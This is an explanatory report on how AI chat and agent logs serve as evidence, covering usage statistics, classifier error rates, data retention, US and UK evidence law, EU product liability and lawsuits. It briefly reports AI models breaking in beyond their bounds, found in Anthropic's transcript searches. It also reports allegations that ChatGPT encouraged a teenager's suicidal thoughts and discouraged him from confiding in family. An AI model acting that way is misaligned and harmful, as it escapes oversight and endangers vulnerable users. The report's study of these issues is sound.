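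Requests for technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and other services outside the sample. A regulator who saw only one product's logs might therefore conclude that a risk had shrunk when people had moved elsewhere.

More recent reports cover more countries and more kinds of use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2026, found that people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as outside it. An Anthropic study of research use, published on 5 November, examined 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). EconoTimes reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but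 that the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. The logs show which work people bring to an assistant, which may not be the work they consider most important.

Agents make conversations a less complete record of use. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who wrote a blog post or article in its chat products typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. That single prompt gives researchers much less evidence of what the user intended.

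OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates how much work people hand to its agent, Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. Because a single request is enough for a user to be counted, these figures do not show how common long tasks are. A model estimated the times from transcripts, and OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than exact". The study also measures use by the amount of text Codex generates. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that this is not the same as completed work or economic value.

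Some studies try to measure risk. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations they studied. People did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. For agents, the software company Cosmic summarises an Anthropic study in which 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is weak evidence of good oversight, since people often approve requests that they should refuse.

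### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose BankGPT had 10,000 conversations and gave harmful advice in 100 of them. The bank searches its logs with a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
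| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 288 conversations, or 2.88%, but only 90 of those flags (about 31%) are correct. Harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If the bank reported 2.88% as the share of harmful conversations, its figure would be almost three times the true share.

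If the bank knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of harmful conversations, *q* the share flagged, *s* the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01

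This recovers the true 1%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. But the answer depends heavily on the error rates. In the next table, the share of flagged conversations stays at 2.88% and only the bank's assumptions about the classifier change.

| Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Implied share of harmful conversations |
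|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2.88% | 0% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.5% |

If the bank does not know the classifier's error rates, its 288 flags are consistent with no harmful advice at all or with twice as much as actually occurred. Running the classifier on more conversations would not help, because that would only give a more precise estimate of the share it flags.

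To measure the classifier's error rates, the bank needs people to read conversations. If staff read 1,000 harmless ones and find that the classifier flagged 20, the rate of wrong flags could be from about 1.1% to 2.9%, allowing for chance. The true share of harmful conversations could then be from almost zero to about 2%. To narrow that range to between 0.9% and 1.1%, staff would have to read about 95,000 harmless conversations, even if they already knew that the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. The bank doesn't have that many, and reading them would expose a great deal of private correspondence to produce one statistic.

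A classifier's error rates also vary with the subject. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for extremely sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a group of unrestrained role-play. The classifiers also often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and with statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Overall error rates will therefore change with the mix of conversations, even if the software stays the same.

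To find these errors, Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers with scores from another model, which they treated as correct. The two agreed fairly well across groups, with a correlation of 0.71. This is an easy way to find weak spots, but it does not measure the true error rates, because both could make the same mistakes.

False positives are a bigger problem when the events are very rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models and found four incidents. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless transcripts would have produced about 4,800 false positives.

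### What the figures leave out

Each study covers one company's customers, so its figures don't describe how people use AI in general. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while an earlier Anthropic study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations did. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the narrower set of conversations in the Claude study.

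The samples also exclude a lot of traffic. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, users who were not logged in, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use but a serious problem in a study of harm, because they remove children, people banned for misuse and conversations that users may have deleted because they were sensitive. Clio's published results on use exclude business customers and anyone who reaches Claude through their own software, so a bank's assistant like BankGPT would not appear in them.

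Models also produce most of the labels. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) measured how often Claude succeeded at a task by asking Claude questions about the transcripts. Models can answer such questions even when there is little evidence. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. Similarly, a model asked what went wrong in each conversation may report a problem even when there was none.

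Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable" and says that Clio's groups cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is. Clio's instructions to the model slightly favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour, so correct advice given without caveats may appear under "overconfidence". Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups, so a change in a group's size may be due to chance.

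Even a correct label doesn't show what the user did next. Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction from the user's following message and found that, by July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. But BankGPT's customer might well have thanked the assistant, because nobody noticed the problem until an underwriter examined the application months later. To count harmful outcomes, the bank would have to link its conversations to its lending records.

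Surveys can fill some of the gaps in interaction logs. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions and learned what they expected AI to do to their jobs, which it could not have learned from the sessions alone. But only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics. Linking also makes the data more sensitive, because it connects a person's opinions and circumstances to their use of the product.

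### Keeping evidence and protecting people

A log that could settle the dispute over BankGPT's advice contains the customer's income and perhaps details of a divorce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it only as long as necessary. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse in some cases, such as when a law requires it to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

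Data minimisation is difficult to apply to logs because one missing field can make a claim impossible to settle, and nobody knows in advance which claims will arise. Keeping everything is hard to reconcile with the GDPR and gives thieves more to steal. A better approach is to list the claims that the bank might have to answer, keep the fields that would settle them for as long as a customer could complain, and delete the rest sooner. The bank would need to suspend deletion once a complaint arrives or a court orders it to preserve records.

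Some business customers, such as banks, negotiate zero-retention agreements, under which the model's provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Such an agreement protects a bank's customers if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it also removes what may be the only independent copy of the bank's exchanges with the model. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic excludes certain accounts with these agreements even from its safety searches, so it could not use its analysis tool Clio to detect misuse in those accounts. A bank that wants both confidentiality and evidence could have a third party keep an encrypted copy for a limited time.

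Employees also have reason to worry about these logs. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so its logs could document half of a programmer's 40-hour week. The time between an agent's recommendation and a manager's approval helps show whether anyone reviewed the decision, but it also measures how fast the manager works.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, show how much an employer can learn about its staff. They followed the same employees over time and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, code produced and sales closed per person both increased. The research is useful, but another employer could use similar data to rank its staff or choose whom to dismiss.

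Using logs to judge workers could also make the logs less reliable as evidence. Some workers already evade record-keeping when it threatens them, and a loan officer who knows that slow approvals count against them will approve faster. An employer could reduce the risk by letting investigators open individual records only for a named incident and showing managers only totals for groups large enough to hide any one person.

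### Deleting the words and keeping the chain

An organisation can reduce what it holds by storing hashes instead of text, as the library by Ojewale and colleagues does. A hash reveals almost nothing about a long, unpredictable message, but anyone who has the hash can test guesses against it. If a field contains only a customer's income in whole euros, a laptop can hash every figure up to a million within seconds to find the match. Software can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it.

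If the organisation needs the text for a while, it can encrypt each customer's conversations with a separate key and later destroy the key, a technique called crypto-erasure. The encrypted text remains, but nobody can read it, even in old backups. The hash chain still verifies because destroying the key doesn't change the hashed data.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses the same term for a slightly different method. aiAuthZ is a gateway that checks who is asking before it allows an agent's tool call, and it adds every decision to a hash chain. It encrypts the messages, arguments and results with a master key. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction in the chain, but it never deletes the entry. The chain can still be verified because its hashes depend on the decision and a fingerprint of the content, which both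 remain.

Kodathala describes clearing the content but not destroying keys. If a backup survived, someone with it and the master key could still read the conversation. If the bank destroyed the master key to erase one customer's data, everyone else's would become unreadable too.

Kodathala argues that this method allows an organisation to erase a person's data and still have an unbroken audit history. The history does stay mathematically intact, but the remaining entries may still identify a customer and show what an agent did for them, so clearing the content might not satisfy an erasure request. Someone could also recover a short, predictable message by guessing it and checking the guess against the stored fingerprint.

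Erasure also removes evidence that someone may need later. BankGPT's trail could still show when the assistant replied, but a customer who had not saved the exact words could not use the trail to prove what the assistant recommended.

### Who outside the company can look

Under the GDPR, customers can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, so BankGPT's customer could request the chat if the bank still had it. Outsiders who want to study other people's conversations mostly depend on what companies choose to share.

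Anyone can download OpenAI's country-level statistics on ChatGPT, which are totals in categories that OpenAI chose and cover only accounts that individuals manage. Researchers can also read the full text of WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them, though it leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic says it may share answers from its research interviews with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices participants make.

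In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, the University of Oxford and METR, design their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic believes no AI company had done this before. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers received descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves. METR, an evaluator, is also reviewing Anthropic's break-in incidents, and that review includes transcripts.

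The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules. The researchers could otherwise publish any findings, including ones that embarrassed the company. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly where a description revealed how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

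These terms do more to protect the independence of the researchers' conclusions than of their data. Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the runs and decided what to release. Researchers could not study business customers' conversations, so they could not have used this programme to find out how often banks' assistants give unsuitable advice.

The researchers also had little chance to catch labelling errors. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them. The Oxford researchers could not have checked this because they had no access to the conversations.

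## The value of AI logs as evidence in court

Outside researchers see only what a company agrees to share, but a court can order the company to hand over the logs themselves. How much the logs then help depends on five questions that are easy to confuse:

- *Relevance*: does the log make a disputed fact more or less likely?
- *Authenticity*: is it the log that the party says it is?
- *Hearsay*: does it repeat what a person said out of court in order to prove that the statement was true?
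- *Reliability*: does the process that produced it give accurate results?
- *Weight*: how much should the judge or jury believe it?

A judge can exclude a log because it is irrelevant, unauthenticated or hearsay, and sometimes because it is unreliable. If the log is admitted, whoever decides the facts, often a jury, decides how much weight to give it.

### One log under the US rules

Suppose BankGPT's customer sues the bank in a US federal court over the unsuitable mortgage. Four entries in the log matter.

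| Entry | How a party uses it | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer types their income | The customer shows that the bank had the figure | No, because the point is that the bank received it |
| Software records that an affordability check ran at 14:02 | Either side shows when the check ran | Not on the usual view, because no person made the statement |
| The assistant recommends an interest-only mortgage | The customer shows what advice they received | No, because the customer is not trying to prove that the advice was right |
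| A loan officer types that the customer understood the risks | The bank shows that the customer did understand them | Yes, so the bank needs an exception |

Relevance is rarely an obstacle. Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only that evidence have some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and all four entries meet that standard.

The standard for authenticity is also low. The bank needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that this is BankGPT's log. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can provide that evidence by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying, if the other side gets notice and a fair chance to object. If a vendor runs the harness, the bank may need the vendor's engineer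 to sign the certification.

The certificate does not prove that a log is complete. An engineer could honestly certify a harness like SWE-agent, which usually records events correctly but leaves out the tool calls it rejects. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the complaint that the rule's wording conflates authenticity with reliability, and reports a warning that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine records.

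The hearsay rule applies only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the use of a Google Earth image with a pin marking the place of an arrest. The software had placed the pin using the coordinates, so the pin was not a person's statement. The same reasoning applies to the logged time of BankGPT's affordability check.

The loan officer's note is different, because a person wrote it. Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, would admit it if:

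- someone with knowledge made the note, or supplied the information, at or near the time
- the bank kept it as part of its regular business, and such notes were a regular practice
- a custodian or other qualified person testifies or certifies to this
- the customer does not show that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

A note the officer wrote straight after the call would probably qualify, but one added after the complaint arrived would be much harder to admit.

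Reliability becomes a separate issue when a party relies on an opinion recorded in the log. Suppose the bank tries to prove that the customer could afford the mortgage by showing that the affordability agent passed it. A human expert who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. But the bank might ask a clerk to print the log, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a clerk who offers no opinion.

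### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony when given by a witness. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers any computer printout.

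On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it instead. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which applies to products of artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but other proof, such as validation tests, could be enough in exceptional circumstances. According to the draft note, authenticating an output under Rule 901(b)(9) or 902(13) would not satisfy the new rule. The note also directs courts to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

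Under the draft, the customer could still use the assistant's recommendation in BankGPT's log to show what advice they received, without proving that the assistant was reliable. But the bank would have to prove that the affordability agent was reliable before using its verdict as evidence that the mortgage was affordable.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes another solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, because nothing in the current rules squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Some AI statements would still be admissible under the existing exceptions. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. An advantage of Bellin's approach is that whether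 a statement is hearsay already depends on why a party offers it, which is the distinction needed for BankGPT's log.

Neither solution is close to becoming federal law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium on the draft for October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Some states are acting separately. Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

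The customer may have only a screenshot of the chat, which the bank could call a fake. The committee has drafted a rule for such disputes but is holding it back, partly because the disputes seem rare. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Under the draft, if the bank alleged that someone had used AI to fabricate the screenshot, it would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The customer would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic.

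### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office prosecuted people using computer records that courts accepted too readily. Its Horizon system, which Fujitsu ran, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, the contractor who ran it, responsible. According to the Law Society Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

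In 2019 High Court judge Fraser ruled on whether the Horizon system could have caused the shortfalls. His ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), describes several kinds of record, which different organisations controlled.

| Record | Who held it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Audit data | Fujitsu, in a store that software could write to only once | Activity in the branch, including every keystroke |
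| Management data, such as the Credence system | The Post Office and its contractors | A processed account of transactions |
| Fault reports and known-error logs | Fujitsu | Bugs that staff had found, and the branches affected |

The audit data was the best evidence of what had happened in a branch, but the Post Office did not consult the full data before deciding how to handle discrepancies. It had to request the data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a certain number per year. Some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from asking. The Post Office relied instead on management data from Credence, although its own witnesses disagreed about whether that system recorded keystrokes.

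A dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows how relying on Credence could lead the Post Office to blame a subpostmaster wrongly. A customer paid a £76.09 telephone bill by withdrawing £80 from a bank account and received £3.91 in change. Credence data indicated that the subpostmaster had then reversed the bill payment, and the Post Office demanded the £76.09. The subpostmaster paid but denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer examined the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

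In her internal Post Office report on Lepton, Helen Rose noted that the system had generated the reversal itself, but that the basic extracts of audit data the Post Office used in court did not make this clear. She worried that staff who did not know which extra reports to request could give a court a false picture. A defendant who received the standard extract might have had a genuine copy of accurate data that lacked the field explaining the loss.

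Defendants also lacked the fault records. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch, affected at least 30 branches. It had probably been in Horizon since 2000, but Fujitsu discovered it only in 2005. A subpostmaster who knew only their own branch could hardly have guessed that others had the same problem. Fujitsu disclosed thousands of its known-error logs only in 2019, some of them after the trial.

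Fraser found that the original Horizon was not robust and that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Even the Post Office's expert accepted 11 of these bugs. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat, and saw no sensible reason not to consult the audit data in a serious dispute, especially a criminal one. He also found that Fujitsu could change branch transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, so even an authentic entry might not prove who had made it.

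The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. A bank that rents its harness from a vendor could end up in a similar position to the Post Office, with its compliance staff relying on a dashboard while the vendor holds the detailed log and the list of known faults.

### Whether courts should presume that computers work

A change in English law made Horizon's records easier to use as evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 placed conditions on computer evidence. As a peer explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), anyone relying on such evidence had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had worked properly at all material times and that any faults had not affected the output. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing the section.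 The Post Office had wanted the repeal, according to the Law Society Gazette.

Courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

The main argument for the presumption is practical. Criminal courts constantly use breath tests, phone records and card payments, and few defendants have reason to dispute the results. Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry's warning that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The presumption is also rebuttable, so a defendant with evidence of a fault can still challenge the record.

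In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry also argued that the presumption did not cause the Horizon convictions. It blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which left subpostmasters unable to challenge the system. This argument has some merit, because section 69 would have required the Post Office to find someone to vouch for Horizon, and people at Fujitsu and the Post Office who insisted for years that it worked might well have done so.

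But the Ministry's explanation also supports the case for reform. A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of faults, which the prosecutor or its supplier usually holds. If they fail to disclose it, the presumption stands, and in practice the defendant has to prove that the computer was wrong. Peers therefore argued that the presumption can reverse the burden of proof. Lord Arbuthnot, one of the peers, cited a minister's letter describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and he noted that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped functioning.

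A reform could set different requirements for a speed camera and a language model. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposes the lightest scrutiny for regulated, rule-based devices, more for semi-automated technologies, and the most for complex probabilistic systems. In a 2021 paper, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should routinely disclose known errors, changes to the system and relevant audits. Such disclosure would probably have helped Horizon defendants more than a certificate would have.

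The presumption that a computer was working correctly is especially awkward for AI because "working correctly" can mean two things. BankGPT's logging software might save every word accurately while the model gives bad advice. If nobody disputes what was said, a court could reasonably presume that the log is accurate, but it should not presume that what the assistant wrote is true.

Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry called for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026, peers debated an amendment to restore section 69, and in March they debated another that would have abolished the presumption. The March amendment would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it on 10 March after discussions with a minister who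 seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has promised a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, but the presumption still applies to defendants.

### When a company has no usable log

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, shifts more of the risk of missing evidence to companies. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

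If an AI system recommends insulin doses and a patient suffers an overdose, the patient must still prove that the system was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Article 10 then allows several presumptions, which the company can rebut.

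| What the court finds | What it presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect | It has the dosing log but will not produce it |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | It lacks a dose limit that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in reasonably foreseeable use | A defect | The system repeats the same dose ten times |
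| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A known dosing error is followed by an overdose |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | The patient cannot work out how the model chose the dose |

A company that never kept a log, unlike one that hides it, may avoid the first presumption, because the disclosure order covers only evidence at the company's disposal. But according to the directive's recitals, the second presumption can apply when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk AI systems begin only in December 2027 or later, so this use of the second presumption will matter more in a few years.

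The last presumption could matter sooner. Without a log, the patient may find it excessively difficult to prove what the system recommended. If so, and if other evidence makes a defect likely, the court must presume one. The company would then want to show that the system had recommended a safe dose and the patient had entered a different one, but the missing log might have been its only proof.

The time limits on claims also make it risky to keep logs only briefly. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually lasts ten years from when the product reached the market, but can last 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could be sued years later without its best defence.

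The directive would not help BankGPT's customer, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as the cost of a bad mortgage. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice might argue that the advice was only information, while the injured person would argue that the software was defective because it generated the advice. Courts will have to decide when such advice is only information and when it makes the software defective.

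### Orders for millions of conversations

The best-known court orders on chat logs come from copyright cases that *The New York Times*, other newspapers and several authors brought against OpenAI. A federal court in New York combined the cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI infringed their copyright by training on their work and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. OpenAI denies infringement and argues that its training was fair use.

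In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The newspapers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already saved under the order.

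A second dispute was over which conversations OpenAI had to disclose. The newspapers had sought 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

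The judges considered conversations without copied articles relevant because they bear on the fair use defence. The plaintiffs could find examples of copying in search results, but to estimate how often it happens, they also need to know how many conversations contain none.

Even a sample of 20 million conversations is an incomplete record. It ran from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so it could not include conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. If the newspapers were right that people who copied articles deleted their chats more often, the sample would understate the copying, and nobody can tell from the surviving logs by how much.

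### A family's reading of a chat log

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT after his death. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in family and gave him harmful information. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stopped the conversations.

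OpenAI denies responsibility. In its response that November, it argued that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safety measures.

Both sides therefore rely on the same kind of record, and both sets of counts could be correct, because a chatbot can suggest a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. The complete conversation is better evidence than either side's selection, and the timestamped flags could help show what OpenAI's systems detected and when. But a flag does not show that any employee saw it, and the log cannot show what Adam would have done if the answers had been different. The family's lawyers would need other evidence for that, such as testimony from people who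 knew Adam and from medical experts.

### Why an admissible log can prove little

A log entry can be relevant to a disputed fact without proving it. Suppose a customer claims that a bank released its assistant, BankGPT, carelessly, and the dispute is whether a manager read the evaluation report before approving the release. The log contains a genuine entry: "Report reviewed. Approved."

Suppose that managers who read such reports leave this entry 95% of the time, and that managers who do not read them still leave it 80% of the time because the form supplies the wording. The ratio of these figures, about 1.19, is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the entry favours the explanation that the manager read the report. A ratio of 1 would make the entry irrelevant. A ratio of 1.19 is enough under Rule 401, which requires only that evidence have some tendency to make a fact more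 or less likely.

If a juror starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that the manager read the report, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 1.19 gives 0.79, a probability of about 44%. The bank's business record is authentic and relevant, but it raises the juror's estimate by only about four percentage points.

Suppose another log shows that the manager approved the release four seconds after first opening the report. Among managers who leave the standard entry, perhaps 2% of those who read the report would approve that quickly, compared with 40% of those who did not. The 2% allows for managers who might have read a printed copy. The new ratio is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, and the probability that the manager read the report falls from 44% to about 4%.

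The percentages are invented. A real court would rarely have such figures, and jurors do not usually reason with explicit odds. But even without numbers, a lawyer can ask how often this entry would appear if the other side were right. If the bank wants its approvals to be stronger evidence, it should ask managers to record something they could hardly write without reading the report, such as which test result worried them and why they accepted it.

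## From a reviewed past to a dependable future

A court judges what a bank has already done, but the bank's managers also use logs to decide what to do next. Suppose they correct BankGPT, release the new version to some customers and review its next 30,000 mortgage recommendations. The reviewers find no unsuitable ones, and a manager proposes offering the assistant to every customer. The argument for doing so has four premises:

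1. The assistant made 30,000 recommendations, and reviewers found no failure among them.
2. If it had failed, the log would have recorded the failure and a reviewer would have recognised it.
3. Future customers and their questions will resemble past ones.
4. The assistant will stay the same.

The manager concludes that failures will be rare. A complete audit trail, checked against an independent record, can establish how many recommendations the assistant made and what they were, but the rest of the argument needs other evidence. Even if every premise holds, the manager still has to work out how often failures will occur.

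### What 30,000 clean uses prove

Let *p* be the chance that any one recommendation is unsuitable, and suppose that each recommendation is independent of the others. The chance of *n* suitable recommendations in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives:

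p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 recommendations, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a record this clean. That is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. If the bank then made 200,000 recommendations at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, about 20 would be unsuitable.

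Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked more directly how long a system that has never failed will go on working. Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They derived a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of a further period *t* without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The table applies the formula to BankGPT, counting recommendations instead of hours.

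| Further recommendations | Chance that all are suitable |
|---|---|
| 3,333 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 50% |
| 270,000 | 10% |

A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean record of the same length. If the bank wants a 90% chance of a year without an unsuitable recommendation, it first needs nine years without one.

### Failures that reviewers do not recognise

The rule of three assumes that reviewers would have recognised every failure. If they recognise only a share *d* of failures, a recommendation has a d × p chance of leading to a recognised failure, and the bound on p becomes 3 / (d × n).

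| Share of failures recognised | Upper bound after 30,000 clean uses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unknown | None |

The last row has no bound because reviewers who could not recognise an unsuitable mortgage would find nothing wrong in any log. BankGPT's reviewers might be in roughly that position. It took an underwriter to spot the original problem, so people who read only conversations could miss most failures of this kind.

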